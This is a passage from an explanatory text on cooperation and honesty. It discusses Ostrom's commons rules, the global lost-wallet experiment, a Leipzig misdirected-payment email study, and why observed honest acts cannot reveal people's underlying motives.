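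Rules of this kind change the payoffs. In the pasture with five herders, the first cow above the agreed 12 brings its owner another 47 litres. If neighbours notice an extra cow half the time, a fine worth 94 litres per cow removes the incentive. A selfish herder would then keep to the limit as long as the others did.

Someone still has to watch for rule-breaking, and everyone would prefer to leave it to someone else. The communities Ostrom studied often gave people their own reason to watch. Törbel's official earned money from fines. Around Valencia, farmers took water from the canals in turn, so the next farmer in line was waiting and would notice if someone took too long. Punishments usually started small and grew with repeated offences. Like generosity in a noisy repeated game, a small first punishment gives someone who broke a rule by mistake or in a bad year little reason to give up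 on the arrangement.

Ostrom's cases disprove the claim that ruin is inevitable, but they cannot show how often groups avoid it, because she chose many of them for having lasted. She also described fisheries elsewhere in Turkey that had failed to agree on workable rules. The cases do not show that people have cooperative instincts either, since keeping to a well-enforced rule can be a best reply even for someone without such instincts. Anger at people who take too much probably helps to enforce such rules, but the rules came from long discussion and trial and error. They served a limited group, since outsiders usually had no right to use the resource and the optimum that members protected did not include outsiders' welfare.

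### Lost wallets

Honesty towards a stranger is a better test of what people do when no such rules protect them. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at places such as banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name.

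Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a shopping list and business cards giving the supposed owner's email address. Some had no money, and others had the local equivalent of $13.45. An employee who cared only about money would keep the cash and not email the owner. Yet employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries.

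In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also used wallets containing $94.15. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the American results.

| Money in the wallet | Reported, three countries together | Public's forecast for the US | Economists' forecast for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

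The public expected larger sums to make people less honest, while the economists expected little change. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* also finds that people underestimate how often others return lost wallets. This pessimism may also discourage cooperation in social dilemmas.

People's greater tendency to return wallets that contain more money fits neither selfishness nor a concern for the total payoff. Returning the cash moves it from the finder to the owner and leaves their combined total unchanged, however large the sum. Someone who cares about the owner, but less than about themselves, should be more tempted to keep the wallet as the sum grows. Cohn and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money.

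Concern for the owner also played a part. Among wallets with $13.45, people were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report those that also held a key. A key is valuable to the owner but useless to the finder, so including one increased what the owner stood to lose without changing what the finder could gain.

Cohn and colleagues looked for selfish explanations too. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not explain the effect of money. People did not expect larger rewards for returning larger sums, and they did not keep the cash and return the rest. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money.

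Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries. The researchers counted only emails, so these figures should not be read as a ranking of honesty. An employee who kept a wallet safe until the owner came back for it would be honest but would count as having failed to report it. The follow-up experiments in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025) support this caution.

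The wallet study also doesn't show whether honesty is a gut reaction. Employees had up to 100 days to write to the wallet's owner, so they had plenty of time to think.

### An email for someone else

In *Intuition, reflection, and prosociality*, Grehl and Tutić (2022) tried to test the role of intuition directly. They emailed people who had taken part in an experiment at a Leipzig laboratory six months earlier. The message thanked a "Marion Koch" for taking part in a study and contained a code for collecting her payment of €6.25 or €21.75. Recipients could tell the laboratory about the error, ignore the message, or try to use the code.

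Of the 744 people in the analysis, about half reported the error, about 40% did nothing, and about 10% tried to take the money. Some of those who did nothing may never have read the email. The amount made no significant difference. A larger payment increased both what the recipient could gain and what Koch would lose, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

Grehl and Tutić extended the social heuristics hypothesis to personal attitudes, predicting that generous attitudes would matter more for people who rely on intuition. They measured attitudes with a questionnaire. They measured reliance on intuition by counting wrong answers to puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake, and by asking people after the experiment how they had decided what to do about the email.

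With both measures, attitudes made more difference among intuitive people, as predicted. Overall, people who said they had followed their gut feeling were more likely to report the error, but those who fell for the puzzles were less likely to, so the two measures gave opposite results on whether intuition makes people more helpful.

The two models disagree about most of the participants. Attitude scores could range from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.68. In the model based on people's own accounts, intuition goes with more helpful behaviour for anyone scoring above about 0.49, which was nearly everyone. In the model based on puzzles, it does so only above about 0.82, which few people reached. The two measures of intuition were almost uncorrelated, so at least one of them probably measures something other than intuition.

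Grehl and Tutić go too far in seeing their results as confirming the hypothesis in real life, because they only measured how intuitive people were, without hurrying them or slowing them down. People who had already done the right thing may have found it natural to say they had not needed to think. Those who fell for the puzzles may have been less careful in general, including about answering emails. The experiment does show that most people who receive a stranger's money by mistake do not try to take it, at least when the sum is small.

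### Unseen payoffs, beliefs and reputations

An honest act can be a selfish best reply if the person thinks they might be caught. Suppose an employee believes that keeping a wallet with $94.15 carries a 5% chance of losing a job worth $2,000 more to them than the next best one. The expected loss is $100, so returning the wallet pays. Another employee might be sure of getting away with it and return the wallet out of sympathy or habit. Both would send the owner the same email, so an observer couldn't tell their motives apart from it.

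Cohn and colleagues could check whether a building had cameras, but not how likely employees thought they were to be caught. The Leipzig participants may have wanted invitations to further paid experiments or suspected that the laboratory could trace the code. A villager in Törbel might have kept to the limit out of loyalty, fear of the fine, or confidence that everyone else was doing the same.

The problem also affects regret. A student who took five minutes longer than a neighbour may have chosen badly and missed the best reply, or may have gladly given up the time to walk with a friend, which could have been their best reply. Researchers cannot use location data to tell these cases apart unless they also know which routes the student knew about and what the student wanted.

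A change that affects one motive and leaves the others alone helps to tell them apart, as when Cohn and colleagues removed the key from the wallets. More emails of the same kind would not help, because they would be ambiguous in the same way. Nobody has found an equally simple way to change what people expect from strangers without also changing their habits.
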